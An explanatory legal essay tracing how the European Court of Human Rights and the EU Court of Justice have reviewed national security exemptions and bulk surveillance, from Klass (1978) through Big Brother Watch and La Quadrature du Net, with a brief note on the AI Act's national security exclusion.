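# How European courts have narrowed national security exemptions, and what it means for AI oversight

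## What a national security exemption does in European law

European laws on data protection, communications and artificial intelligence contain exemptions, which are clauses that free national security work from some or all of the laws' rules. How much freedom they give can depend on who does the work. Suppose a government wants to screen a country's phone records for signs of a terrorist plot. These records, which lawyers call traffic and location data, show who called whom, when, how and from where, but not what anyone said. If the government obliges telephone companies to do the screening, judges can review that obligation under EU law, but if an intelligence service does it alone, with its own equipment, the operation may fall outside EU law.

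EU law applies to what communications companies do for national security, but not to what intelligence services do alone. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance*, trace this distinction to two judgments that the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, gave in October 2020. The exclusion for intelligence services is less clear-cut than it sounds, because most phone records are first held by a company. Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, argues that EU data protection law still applies when a security agency processes data that a private company first collected. An agency that taps a cable itself is a clearer example of work outside EU law.

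### Exclusions and derogations

An exclusion places an activity outside a law, so none of the law's safeguards apply to it. A derogation permits limits on certain rights or duties under a law that otherwise stays in force, subject to conditions that a court can check.

The difference between an exclusion and a derogation matters in practice once somebody complains. If the government relies on an exclusion, the judge decides whether the activity falls within the clause, and if it does, the claim under that law is over. If the government relies on a derogation, the case continues, and the government has to point to the legislation that authorises the measure, name the aim, and show that the measure goes no further than the aim requires. Until it has done so, the complainant keeps the rights that the law gives.

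Governments tend to argue first that their activities fall outside EU law. According to the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2020), the British government did so when the campaign group Privacy International challenged the UK intelligence agencies' bulk collection of communications data. The government also argued that the safeguards the Court of Justice had demanded in an earlier data retention case would undermine the agencies' ability to work. The British tribunal hearing the case asked the Court of Justice whether the activities came within EU law and, if so, what followed, so a government win on the first question would have made the second unnecessary.

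Exclusion from EU law appeals to governments partly because it protects secrecy. To defend a derogation, a government may have to explain how many people's records it holds, for how long, what the records have helped to find and why a narrower search would not have worked, all of which intelligence services try to keep secret. Exclusion also gives the services certainty, since they need not guess how a court will judge a programme years after it began. There is also a constitutional argument that the EU has only the powers its Member States have conferred on it, and they never gave it responsibility for protecting the state itself.

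The objection is that the scope of an exclusion depends on how the excluded activity is defined. If a government can decide this by labelling a programme "national security", it can also exempt border control or ordinary policing from the law. Vogiatzoglou reports this fear among civil society organisations, and adds that the lack of a common definition across Member States makes it worse.

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, contains a similar exclusion. Article 2(3), as it stood in July 2026, exempts AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*). None of the Act's safeguards apply to these systems, including its bans on certain practices and its requirements for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)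 amended other paragraphs of Article 2 but left this exclusion unchanged.

### The clauses themselves

Most arguments start from Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union (TEU), which commits the EU to respecting its members' "essential State functions," including maintaining territorial integrity, law and order, and national security. The article ends by stating that "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State."

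That sentence supports at least two readings. On the wide reading, EU law does not apply to any measure a state takes for its national security. On the narrow reading, each state decides how to protect itself but must still respect EU law when its methods fall in a field the EU regulates, such as the duties of telephone companies. In support of the narrow reading, the same paragraph also lists law and order as an essential state function, and the EU has still legislated on police data, so being listed cannot be enough to keep EU law out. In support of the wide reading, only national security gets the extra sentence, and governments can fairly ask what it is for if it changes nothing.

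The treaty also does not define national security. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou find no single accepted definition in EU law, and they point to the difficulty of separating it from public security, a related concept that does fall within EU law. In its 2010 *Tsakouridis* judgment, the Court of Justice described threats to public security as including danger to "the survival of the population" and "a risk to military interests", which most readers would consider national security matters. Terrorism falls under both concepts. Much therefore depends on which label is applied, even though the two overlap.

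Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) deals separately with arms. *Legal Basis for Regulating Military Strategic Procurement* (Meershoek, 2022) traces it to the period after the European Defence Community failed in the 1950s, when the founders of the European Economic Community wanted to keep military sovereignty at the national level. In the consolidated text (European Union, 2016), the article has two parts. The first says that no state has to supply information if it considers disclosure contrary to "the essential interests of its security". The second lets a state take the measures it considers necessary to protect those interests in connection with the production of or trade in "arms, munitions and war material", provided they do not harm competition in products that are not for specifically military purposes. The second part applies to a list of products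 that the Council, where national ministers meet, drew up in 1958 and can change only by unanimity.

Article 346 shows that the same words can be read as an exclusion or as a derogation. According to Randazzo, in *Article 346 and the qualified application of EU law to defence*, people once read its arms provision as putting the whole defence sector outside EU law. Without any change to the text, the case law of the Court of Justice has since made it a derogation that states must justify case by case, in exceptional situations.

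The data protection laws are more explicit, since each contains an exclusion and a derogation side by side.

| Law | Exclusion | Derogation |
|---|---|---|
| Data Protection Directive (1995) | Article 3(2): activities outside Community law, and "in any case" data processing that concerns public security, defence, State security or criminal law | Article 13: states may restrict listed rights and duties where necessary for national security, defence and other aims |
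| ePrivacy Directive (2002), on the confidentiality of electronic communications | Article 1(3): almost the same list, for "activities" | Article 15(1): states may restrict listed rights and duties by legislation that is necessary, appropriate and proportionate in a democratic society |
| General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR (2016), successor to the 1995 directive | Article 2(2): activities outside the scope of Union law; Member States' work under the common foreign and security policy; police and criminal justice work, which has a separate directive | Article 23: EU or national law may restrict listed rights and duties if it respects their essence and is necessary and proportionate |

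The pairing causes the most difficulty in the ePrivacy Directive. Article 1(3) excludes state security from the directive's scope, while Article 15(1) lists it as a reason for restricting rights under the directive. If Article 1(3) covered every measure with a security aim, the mention of national security in Article 15(1) would be redundant. One way to give both articles effect is to apply Article 1(3) to the state's own activities and Article 15(1) to the duties it imposes on companies. This reasoning underlies the contrast between the telephone company and the intelligence service. It also means treating two searches of the same records differently, depending on who carries them out.

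The GDPR omits the old "in any case" list. Article 2(2)(a) refers only to activities outside the scope of Union law and does not mention national security. Recital 16, in the preamble, gives "activities concerning national security" as an example of such activities, as GDPR.eu's *Recital 16 Not applicable to activities regarding national and common security* shows. A recital helps judges interpret an article but cannot add an exclusion that the article lacks. Article 2(2)(a) therefore excludes national security activities only if they fall outside the scope of Union law, and the Court of Justice ultimately decides where that scope ends.

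Much of the law still applies under a derogation such as Article 23. That article lets states restrict people's rights to information, access, correction and erasure, for example, but it does not let them remove the requirement of a lawful basis for using the data or the independent data protection authority. The restricting law must also include provisions, where relevant, on matters such as the categories of data, the storage periods and the safeguards against abuse. Article 2(2), by contrast, exempts the processing from all of these rules.

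### Two courts and how cases reach them

The Court of Justice interprets EU law for all 27 Member States. People who object to their own country's surveillance law normally cannot take it there themselves, so they sue in a national court. If the case depends on a point of EU law, the national judge can pause it and refer a question to the Court of Justice. A national court of last instance generally has to do so, unless the answer is already clear. The Court of Justice explains what EU law requires in a preliminary ruling, and the national court then decides the case accordingly. The 2020 judgments answered questions from the UK's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the French Council of State and the Belgian Constitutional Court (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2020, press release).

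The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also sue a Member State that it believes has broken EU law, even if no private litigant has brought a case. It must first give the state a formal chance to respond and comply.

In many of the important cases, an Advocate General publishes a reasoned opinion before the judges decide, proposing how the Court of Justice should resolve the case. Advocates General are members of the Court, but they do not take part in the decision and their opinions do not bind the judges. The opinions are still worth reading because they often discuss in detail alternatives that the judgment deals with in a sentence, and because differences between the opinion and the judgment can show which points were open to dispute.

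The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies the European Convention on Human Rights and is separate from the EU. The Convention binds 46 states, including every EU Member State and the United Kingdom. A person who claims to be the victim of a violation by one of these states can apply to the court directly. They must first have tried the effective remedies available at home, and must apply within four months of the final national decision (six months before a 2022 rule change). States can also bring cases against each other. A judgment binds the losing state, and a committee of government representatives supervises how the state carries it out. The court has no Advocates General and cannot strike down a national law.

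In security cases, EU law and the European Convention on Human Rights differ mainly in what they cover. As Vogiatzoglou points out, the Convention does not exclude national security. It treats security as a ground for limiting certain rights, such as the right to private life, and the state has to justify the limit. An intelligence service that screens phone records on its own may therefore fall outside the jurisdiction of the EU Court of Justice but still have to answer to the European Court of Human Rights. In that case, its government avoids EU law, which imposes detailed statutory duties and requires national judges to set aside conflicting national law immediately.

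### The Charter and the proportionality test

The EU's own catalogue of rights, the Charter of Fundamental Rights, includes the rights to private life, data protection and an effective remedy before a court. It always binds the EU institutions, but under Article 51 it binds Member States only when they implement EU law.

The choice between exclusion and derogation therefore also affects whether the Charter applies. A state that relies on a derogation is limiting rights that EU law grants, on terms that EU law sets, so it is implementing EU law and the Charter applies. If a statute instead excludes the state's activity, the state is free of that statute's obligations, and the Charter doesn't apply either unless some other EU law covers the activity. If none does, the remaining protections are national constitutions and the Convention.

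Where the Charter does apply, Article 52(1) sets the conditions for limiting a right. The power to make telephone companies screen everyone's records, for example, must have a basis in a law that defines how far the interference goes. It must leave the essence of the right intact, meaning the core that no security aim can justify taking away. It must also pursue an aim that the EU recognises as legitimate, and preventing terrorism plainly qualifies.

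The court then tests proportionality. It first asks whether the screening is suitable, meaning whether it can help to find plotters. This test is easy to meet. It next asks whether the screening is necessary, or whether the government could do about as well with something less intrusive, such as screening only the records of people with some link to a suspect, or only those from one area for a few weeks. Last, it weighs what the measure adds to security against the burden on everyone whose calls are screened, most of whom will have done nothing wrong. A measure can fail this step even if no milder one would work as well. Surveillance cases tend to be decided on the last two steps, where governments start at a disadvantage because the Court of Justice has long held, as Vogiatzoglou notes, that judges must read security derogations strictly.

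The Strasbourg court applies a similar test in different words. An interference with private life must be in accordance with the law, pursue a legitimate aim and be "necessary in a democratic society". Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou observe that the court may allow states a wider margin of appreciation, or room for their own judgment, when national security is at stake. The court has never defined national security and does not always separate it from public security, but it has held that states may not stretch the term "beyond its natural meaning".

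## The European Court of Human Rights and secret surveillance since 1978

The European Convention on Human Rights has no exclusion for national security, so a government cannot end a case at the Strasbourg court by showing that its intelligence service was protecting the state. Article 8(2) lists national security among the aims that can justify limits on private life and correspondence, and the court has reviewed intelligence services on that basis for nearly fifty years.

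The court supervises states' secret surveillance even though it allows them a wide margin of appreciation. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), its most detailed judgment on the subject, it said this supervision is needed because a system of secret surveillance can "undermine or even destroy the proper functioning of democratic processes" in the name of defending them.

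Most of these cases are about statutes rather than particular operations. The applicant rarely knows what the service did and the government rarely says, so the judges ask whether national law sets clear limits on the power and provides enough checks against abuse. A state can lose even if nobody has shown that it spied on the wrong person. It can often fix the violation by rewriting the statute, without giving up the surveillance.

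### Complaining about surveillance that nobody can prove

The Convention lets people complain only if they claim to be victims of a violation, which is difficult when the state keeps the violation secret. The court addressed this problem in *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978). Five German lawyers had challenged a statute called the G 10, which let the authorities open mail and listen to telephone calls. According to the judgment, they objected that the authorities had no duty to tell people about the surveillance afterwards and that nobody could challenge it in the ordinary courts.

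At the hearing, the German government said that it had never put any of the five under surveillance. The court held that they could still claim to be victims, because otherwise a state could avoid review by keeping its surveillance secret. It also reasoned that such a law affects everyone who uses the post or the telephone, since the possibility of monitoring alone makes people less free in what they say.

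Germany nevertheless won the case. Under the G 10, a parliamentary board and a commission it appointed oversaw the surveillance. The court accepted this arrangement, although it considered a judge preferable in principle. It also accepted that the authorities did not have to tell people afterwards that they had been under surveillance if doing so would defeat its purpose.

Later judgments differed on how much an applicant had to show, and the court settled the point in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015). It first asks whether the law could affect the applicant, either as a member of a group it targets or as a user of a service it covers. It then considers whether people who suspect surveillance have an effective way to complain in their own country. If they don't, the mere existence of the law counts as an interference. If they do, the applicant must show that their own situation puts them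 at risk of surveillance, which makes the state harder to sue in Strasbourg.

### The minimum safeguards

The court first developed its list of safeguards in cases about police wiretaps. It applied the list to intelligence work in *Weber and Saravia v. Germany* (2006), which concerned Germany's "strategic monitoring", a programme that searched international telecommunications for catchwords. As *Big Brother Watch* restates the list, national law must set out:

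1. the kinds of offence that can justify interception;
2. the categories of people whose communications the authorities may intercept;
3. a limit on how long interception may last;
4. the procedure for examining, using and storing the data;
5. the precautions for passing the data to others;
6. the circumstances in which the authorities may or must erase the data.

The court set out these safeguards in *Weber* even though it rejected the complaint as manifestly ill-founded. Two years later, in *Liberty and Others v. the United Kingdom*, it applied the same standards to a British programme that collected communications in bulk, and ruled against the state. It saw no reason to apply different principles on the clarity of the law to general surveillance than to the tapping of one person's telephone.

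*Zakharov* concerned a Russian system that required mobile operators to install equipment giving the security services direct access to calls. The Grand Chamber, which hears the court's most important cases, confirmed that the six safeguards also apply to interception for national security. It also examined who supervised the services, whether people learned of the surveillance afterwards and what remedies they had. It criticised Russian courts for approving the interception of all calls in the area of a crime without naming a person or a number.

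In *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016), the court considered a law that let anti-terrorism police carry out secret surveillance with the justice minister's approval. The law could be used against virtually anyone in Hungary, and the court found a violation. It held that surveillance must be strictly necessary and objected to leaving approval to a politician. In a separate opinion in *Big Brother Watch*, Judge Pinto de Albuquerque reads the Hungarian judgment as requiring individual suspicion for every measure. On that reading, an intelligence service could not lawfully collect millions of people's messages to search them for suspects.

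### How bulk interception works

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents about American and British surveillance. Campaign groups, journalists and others then brought bulk interception back to the court by suing the United Kingdom. A Swedish foundation, Centrum för rättvisa, already had a case pending against Sweden. The Grand Chamber decided both cases on 25 May 2021.

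The British case concerned GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, which intercepted internet traffic on undersea cables. Each cable may contain several channels, called bearers, and there are about 100,000 bearers worldwide. A parliamentary committee had described two GCHQ systems, each covering only a small percentage of bearers. One compared traffic with "selectors", such as the email address of a known target, and discarded everything that did not match. The other ran more complex searches on fewer bearers and produced an index of items, which were the only ones analysts could open.

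The court divided this process into four stages. First, the service intercepts communications and briefly keeps them and their traffic data. It then applies selectors, mostly by machine. Next, analysts examine the selected material. Finally, the service keeps and uses the results, for example by including them in a report or sending them to another country.

The British government argued that meaningful interference occurred only when the service selected a message for examination. The court disagreed and held that Article 8 applies at every stage, but it considered the intrusion greater at each step. It said that intercepting communications and immediately discarding some of them "does not constitute a particularly significant interference", and that the need for safeguards is greatest once an analyst reads a message or studies a particular person.

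The court gave traffic data the same protection as content, though national rules for the two need not be identical. It was not persuaded that collecting traffic data in bulk is necessarily less intrusive than collecting content, because an intelligence service can use traffic data to map a person's contacts, movements and browsing.

### Why the court accepted it

The court allowed bulk interception mainly because terrorists, hostile states and criminal networks use technology that helps them avoid detection, and because some threats, such as cyberattacks, exist only in digital form. It also distinguished bulk interception from police wiretaps, which usually target a suspect in a criminal investigation. Intelligence services may use bulk interception to look for threats they do not yet know about, often abroad.

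As evidence that the bulk power was needed, the judgment cites the United Kingdom's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, who had studied a great deal of secret material. The reviewer's team considered alternatives, including targeted interception and human informants, and concluded that no combination of them could replace the bulk power. The Strasbourg judges had not seen the secret material, so they relied on the reviewer's assessment on this point.

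Having accepted the purpose, the court decided that the first two *Weber* safeguards did not suit this kind of surveillance. A service looking for unknown threats cannot easily list offences or categories of people in advance, and the court considered "reasonable suspicion" less relevant for the same reason. It instead required "end-to-end safeguards". The authorities must assess necessity and proportionality at each stage, a body independent of the government must approve the operation at the start, and the operation must have independent supervision while it runs and independent review afterwards.

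The approving body does not have to be a court. It must know the purpose of the operation and which bearers or routes the service is likely to intercept, and the authorisation must at least identify the types of selector. The European Court accepted that listing every selector would be impractical because there are so many and they change often. Before using a selector tied to an identifiable person, the service must also record why the selector is necessary and proportionate, and have that justification checked internally.

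To judge a whole regime, the court now asks whether national law clearly defines eight things:

1. the grounds for authorising bulk interception;
2. the circumstances in which the service may intercept a person's communications;
3. the authorisation procedure;
4. the procedures for selecting, examining and using material;
5. the precautions for passing material to others;
6. the limits on interception and storage, and the rules on deletion;
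7. the arrangements for independent supervision, including the supervisor's powers when it finds a breach;
8. the arrangements for independent review afterwards, including the reviewer's powers.

The court weighs these together in what it calls a global assessment, so strength under one heading can make up for weakness under another. For example, it allowed Britain's fairly broad grounds for interception and relied on safeguards elsewhere in the system.

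### What the United Kingdom and Sweden failed on

Both states lost, for largely different reasons.

| Safeguard | United Kingdom, under its 2000 Act | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Approval at the start | Inadequate: a government minister issued warrants | Adequate: a special court issued permits |
| Control of selectors | Inadequate: warrant applications did not give categories, and selectors for identifiable people needed no prior internal approval | Adequate |
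| Sending material abroad | Adequate: services had to take reasonable steps to ensure that the recipient protected it | Inadequate: the agency had no duty to consider privacy before sharing |
| Deletion | Adequate, though the court wanted the actual storage periods in published rules | Adequate overall, but with no clear rule for material without personal data |
| Supervision during the operation | Adequate | Adequate |
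| Review afterwards | Adequate | Inadequate: the supervisor also reviewed complaints, and decisions lacked reasons |

The British failings all concerned the early stages of interception. The minister's certificate describing what analysts could examine used phrases as general as "material providing intelligence on terrorism", which the court found made the lack of control over selectors worse. The commissioner responsible for overseeing interception had inspected 970 warrants in 2016, equal to 61 percent of the number in force at the end of that year, and anyone who suspected interception could complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. The court praised both safeguards but found that they could not compensate for the earlier failings, which violated Article 8. It also found that the British rules did too little to protect journalists' confidential material.

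Sweden had come closer to meeting the standard. A smaller chamber had found no violation in 2018 (Voorhoof, 2021), but the Grand Chamber reversed that result by 15 votes to 2 (European Court of Human Rights press release, 2021). In *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021), the Grand Chamber called the gap in the rules on sharing information with foreign partners a substantial shortcoming. Swedish law allowed the signals agency to send seriously compromising private information abroad even if it had little intelligence value. The government replied that partner services share an interest in secrecy, but the judges considered this an insufficient safeguard.

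The other serious problem was the Swedish Foreign Intelligence Inspectorate, whose "dual role" the judgment's headnote lists among the shortcomings. The court was satisfied with the Inspectorate's supervision of the agency, which had included 102 inspections in eight years and was backed by the power to order the agency to stop collecting data or to destroy it. But the Inspectorate also examined complaints, so it could end up reviewing its own earlier work. People who complained did not get a reasoned decision, so they had little way of knowing whether anyone had looked at their case properly.

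### The objection that the court normalised mass surveillance

The sharpest criticism came from judges who agreed that the British system violated the Convention. Judge Pinto de Albuquerque wrote that the court had "opened the gates for an electronic 'Big Brother' in Europe". In his view, the majority had treated bulk interception as inevitable and then relaxed the safeguards to fit it. He called the government's argument circular: bulk interception could not require suspicion because it was untargeted, and it was untargeted because it did not require suspicion.

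He also objected that the government had not disclosed how many selectors it used or how many bearers it intercepted, and that the court had not insisted on finding out. He read the court's own research as showing that 23 European states prohibited untargeted bulk interception while only seven operated such systems. He added that Council of Europe bodies had found mass surveillance ineffective at preventing terrorism, contrary to the British reviewer's conclusion. The judgment does not really resolve that disagreement, and outsiders cannot resolve it without the secret material.

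In a joint opinion, Judges Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak argued that minimum safeguards should be compulsory, whereas the global assessment lets a state make up for a missing one with something else. They doubted that a colleague in the same organisation would judge a request fairly, and wanted a judge to approve any selector tied to an identifiable person. They warned that without a threshold similar to reasonable suspicion, the approving body would have little to check the request against.

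*Not So Grand* (2021), a commentary published by an academic information law centre, criticises the court for no longer treating access to data, on its reading of the judgment, as "a separate and further interference" with private life. The four-stage scheme does require more protection as the process goes on, though it makes each step look like part of one operation.

The court divided more deeply over foreign intelligence. By 12 votes to 5, the judges accepted the British rules on receiving material from foreign services, which did not require independent approval. Pinto de Albuquerque gave the example of a message between two Londoners that passes through a server in the United States. An independent body must have approved the operation if GCHQ intercepts the message on the cable, but not if the NSA intercepts it and gives GCHQ a copy. The majority relied on rules against using foreign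 partners to get around domestic law, but the dissenters replied that such rules need independent enforcement.

The criticism that the 2021 judgments normalised bulk interception is partly right. The court had already accepted the practice in principle in *Weber* and *Liberty*, but the 2021 judgments removed the expectation, which *Szabó* had encouraged, that the state would need some suspicion first. They also required independent approval at the outset, which the old British system lacked.

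### Rulings since 2021

In 2023, the court extended the protections of *Big Brother Watch* to people outside the surveilling country. The United Kingdom had argued that an IT professional and a security researcher who lived abroad were outside its jurisdiction. Computer Weekly's *GCHQ breached privacy rights of IT professional and security researcher* reports that the judges compared interception to a search of someone's home, which takes place where the home is even if the owner is away. The interference had happened in the United Kingdom, so the two could rely on the Convention.

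The court has also examined newer techniques, including facial recognition in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), it found that Russia had violated Article 8 by requiring messaging services to store all users' communications and to help the authorities decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages. The court considered the decryption duty disproportionate because it risked weakening encryption for every user, including people not suspected of any crime.

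In *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland* (2024), five Polish activists and lawyers challenged Poland's surveillance system as a whole, without proving that anyone had watched them. The European Court of Human Rights found three violations, according to its press release (2024). They concerned covert "operational control", such as wiretapping, the retention of communications data for possible later use, and secret surveillance under the Anti-Terrorism Act. Poland had argued that it needed these powers against terrorism and criminal gangs, according to Courthouse News. Judges already had a part in operational control, but the European Criminal Bar Association, which intervened in the case, reports that their review did not adequately make up for the weak safeguards (ECBA, 2024).

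Three judgments from 2026 apply similar reasoning to intelligence methods other than bulk interception. *Szelényi and Others v. Hungary* (2026) concerned "integrity testing", in which the authorities secretly check the honesty of certain state employees and may use intelligence methods. The court found that the authorities ordered the tests indiscriminately and without adequate safeguards.

*Green Alliance v. Bulgaria* (2026) concerned undercover agents rather than the interception of communications. Bulgaria's security agency could place "agents on cover" inside private organisations and the liberal professions. ACA-Europe (2026) explains that these agents hid their work for the agency but had no authority to use covert surveillance equipment. Green Alliance could not show that an agent had joined the association, but the court held that the mere existence of the rules interfered with its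 rights. Vassileva (2026) notes that the judges unanimously found that Bulgarian law lacked effective guarantees against arbitrary action.

Two months later, in *Kanev and Bulgarian Helsinki Committee v. Bulgaria* (2026), the court considered the same agency's refusal to say whether it had gathered or held intelligence on the applicants. The court again found a violation, because Bulgarian law lacked effective safeguards against arbitrary and unlawful processing of their information. These cases extend Strasbourg review well beyond interception, though the court still mainly examines whether the law contains enough checks.

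### What Strasbourg review cannot do

Review in Strasbourg is slow. Centrum för rättvisa applied in 2008 and won in 2021. The first British applicants waited almost eight years, and by the time they won, Parliament had replaced the 2000 Act's interception regime with a law that required judicial approval. The standing rule lets people challenge a power before they can prove that anyone has used it against them, but the intelligence service can usually keep using the power while the case continues.

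A win may also change little for the applicant. In *Kanev* and *Szelényi*, the court treated the finding of a violation as sufficient redress for non-financial harm, so it awarded no money for it. After a ruling, national authorities still have to write the new rules and run the bodies that apply them.

Some states comply with the court's judgments more readily than others. Bulgaria lost a case about its secret surveillance law in 2007, changed the law, and lost again in 2022 because the new safeguards were still inadequate. Russia, whose interception system the court condemned in *Zakharov*, ceased to be a party to the Convention in September 2022.

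The court also has no inspectors, and an intelligence service does not have to show it a system before buying or using one, so any check before deployment has to come from national law. Applicants can bring cases only against states, so the company that builds a system does not have to answer to the court for its design.

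## From passenger data to phone records: the EU court's surveillance rulings, 2006 to 2020

EU law, unlike the Convention, puts duties on companies as well as on states. Telephone and internet companies hold most of the records that security services want, so the Court of Justice has been able to review much state surveillance by examining what governments require these companies to do. In its first large case on security and personal data, in 2006, however, the court held that EU data protection law did not apply because of the purpose for which the authorities wanted the data, even though private airlines were handing it over.

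### The passenger-data ruling

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States required airlines flying to, from or across its territory to give US customs authorities electronic access to their reservation systems. The records included each passenger's name, address, payment details, seat number and history of missed flights. In June 2002 the European Commission warned that the requirement could conflict with EU law, because the 1995 Data Protection Directive generally allowed transfers only to countries that protected the data adequately. The United States postponed the rules but refused to give up its right to penalise airlines that did not comply after 5 March 2003. Several large European airlines then granted access.

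The Commission obtained undertakings from US customs and in May 2004 declared the protection adequate. The Council approved an agreement with the United States three days later. The European Parliament, which had objected to both steps, asked the Court of Justice to annul them. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (2006), the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, intervened before the court for the first time, in support of the Parliament.

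The Parliament argued that the arrangement breached fundamental rights and was disproportionate. Although it wanted more privacy, it also argued that the 1995 directive excluded the transfers because they served state security and law enforcement, so the Commission had no power under the directive to approve them. The Commission replied that airlines are private businesses and that the exclusion covered only the activities of public authorities. It relied on *Lindqvist* (2003), a case about a Swedish church volunteer's web page, in which the Court of Justice had described the excluded activities as those of the state.

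In *European Parliament v Council of the European Union* (2006), the judges accepted the Parliament's argument about the exclusion. They agreed that EU law covers airlines' initial collection of the data to sell tickets, but found the transfer to US customs different in nature because it was not needed to fly the passengers. The transfer served public security and law enforcement, within "a framework established by the public authorities". The exclusion therefore applied even though private companies had collected the data commercially and arranged the transfer themselves.

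The Court annulled both decisions without examining the arguments about rights. An abstract on European Sources Online says the outcome could be called a "Pyrrhic victory" for the Parliament, because it had won by establishing that the directive's protections did not apply. Mendez connects the case with the EU's "Byzantine pillar structure" in *Annulment of Commission Adequacy Decision and Council Decision*. The EU then dealt with police and criminal justice under a separate part of its treaties, the "third pillar", in which the Parliament had little say. The EU negotiated the replacement agreement under that pillar.

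### Phone records, 2009 to 2018

The next dispute was about the Data Retention Directive, which the EU had adopted in March 2006. It required telephone companies to keep traffic and location data for between six months and two years, so that the authorities could use the data against serious crime. Ireland argued that a law with this purpose belonged in the third pillar and could not be single-market legislation. The passenger-data ruling seemed to support Ireland, but the Court of Justice rejected the argument in 2009. The court reasoned that the directive regulated what service providers did in the internal market and contained no rules on what the authorities did with the data.

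This is hard to reconcile fully with the 2006 ruling, since the airlines were also commercial companies. But the Court had begun to give more weight to who carried out the duty than to the reason for it.

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the court declared the Data Retention Directive invalid. No government could use the national security exemption, because the directive was an EU law and the Charter always binds the EU institutions. The directive covered practically everyone who used a telephone or the internet, including people with no link to any crime, and set no real limits on the authorities' access to the records. An opinion by Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2021) sums up the defect as a disproportionate interference with private life and data protection.

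Many states kept their own retention laws. Woods, writing on the day of the next judgment, describes that case as a test of the national laws that had outlived the directive. Governments could argue that retention had become a purely national matter, but the older ePrivacy Directive was still in force, including the conditions in its Article 15(1).

The next judgment, *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), decided a Swedish and a British case together. Tele2, a telephone company, had stopped storing records after *Digital Rights Ireland*, and the Swedish regulator ordered it to start again. In the United Kingdom, the politician Tom Watson and others challenged a retention law that Parliament had passed within months of the 2014 ruling. The British government accepted that EU law covered the duty to keep records, but argued that it did not cover the authorities' access to them.

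The Court of Justice held that the ePrivacy Directive applied both when operators stored data and when they handed them over, since both are forms of processing. A security or crime-fighting aim alone could not take a law outside the directive, because Article 15(1) would then have almost nothing left to regulate. The court also held that states could not require operators to keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime, though they could require targeted retention. Except in urgent cases, a court or independent body had to approve access in advance.

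*Ministerio Fiscal* (2018) shows that a government can get access to data even when the court rejects its claim that EU law does not apply. Spanish police investigating the theft of a wallet and a mobile phone wanted to know who owned the SIM cards used in the phone over the next twelve days. Spain argued that the directive did not apply because a criminal investigation was an activity of the state. The Court of Justice held that it did apply, because the rules on access also regulated the telephone companies. But the court found that the names of SIM card owners revealed little about their private lives, so the interference was not serious and the police did not need a serious crime to justify it.

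None of these cases settled what happens when the data go to an intelligence service. *Tele2* was mainly about crime, and the judges in that case did not discuss the passenger-data ruling. The British government relied on that ruling when Privacy International sued.

### The governments' case in 2020, and the "mere fact" formula

The Court of Justice gave its two main judgments on 6 October 2020. *Privacy International* came from the United Kingdom, where ministers had used a 1984 telecommunications law to make operators send bulk traffic and location data to the intelligence agencies. *La Quadrature du Net*, named after a French digital rights group, combined French and Belgian cases about laws that made providers keep such data for a year.

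In *La Quadrature du Net* (paragraphs 89 and 90), France, the United Kingdom and several other governments argued that the laws protected national security, that the work of intelligence services is an essential function of the state, and that Article 4(2) TEU leaves this work to the Member States alone. In their view, the exclusion in Article 1(3) of the ePrivacy Directive reflected that division of powers. The passenger-data ruling showed that such an exclusion could also cover companies.

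This argument is somewhat persuasive. An operator has no business reason to keep a year of old call records and would often prefer to delete them. When it stores them on government orders, it is arguably acting for the state, as a contractor would.

The Court first repeated its point from *Tele2* about Article 15(1) of the ePrivacy Directive, then turned to the treaty. In paragraph 99 it accepted that each state defines its essential security interests and decides how to protect them. However, it held that the "mere fact" that a state has taken a measure to protect national security does not make EU law inapplicable or release the state from its duty to comply. It took this formula from earlier cases on other subjects, including the printing of Austrian passports and the secret evidence used to exclude a man known as ZZ from the United Kingdom.

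Under the formula, a government cannot avoid EU law merely by citing national security, but a security measure falls within EU law only if some EU rule covers the activity in question. For call records, that rule was the ePrivacy Directive. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the two judgments, the directive covers national laws that require providers to retain data or forward it to the intelligence authorities.

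### Paragraph 101 and the 1995 wording

The Court of Justice still had to explain why EU law covered telephone companies when it had not covered airlines, since a public authority had required both to supply data for security reasons. It left the 2006 ruling in place and distinguished it by comparing the wording of the two directives.

The 1995 directive excluded "processing operations concerning public security, defence, State security". In paragraph 101, the judges accepted that these words covered all such processing, whoever carried it out. On this reading, a telephone company storing records on government orders could have fallen outside the 1995 directive, just as the airlines had. But the judges read the ePrivacy Directive as excluding only "activities of the State", so whether it applies depends on who is processing the data. It applies to processing by a communications provider,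 even if the government ordered it.

The wording of the two directives differs less than this suggests. In both, the phrase "activities of the State" appears in the item on criminal law. For security and defence, the 1995 directive refers to "processing operations" and the ePrivacy Directive to "activities", and neither expressly requires that the state carry them out. The idea that the exclusion concerns the state's own activities goes back to *Lindqvist*, which was about the 1995 directive. The Commission relied on that passage of *Lindqvist* in the passenger-data case and lost.

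Other provisions of the ePrivacy Directive give the Court better support. Article 3 applies the directive to data processing connected with public communications services, which is what the operators do. Article 15(1) lists security as a reason for restricting rights, and it expressly mentions laws that require data retention for a limited period. It would be strange for the directive to regulate such laws if they fell outside its scope.

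The 1995 directive also let states restrict rights for national security, under Article 13, but unlike the ePrivacy Directive, it had no passage about ordering companies to keep data. Article 13 could still be useful even if the exclusion was broad. For example, it could let a bank not tell a customer that a security service had asked about their account. The Court of Justice was therefore right to treat the directives differently, although the structure of the ePrivacy Directive is a stronger reason than the choice between two nouns.

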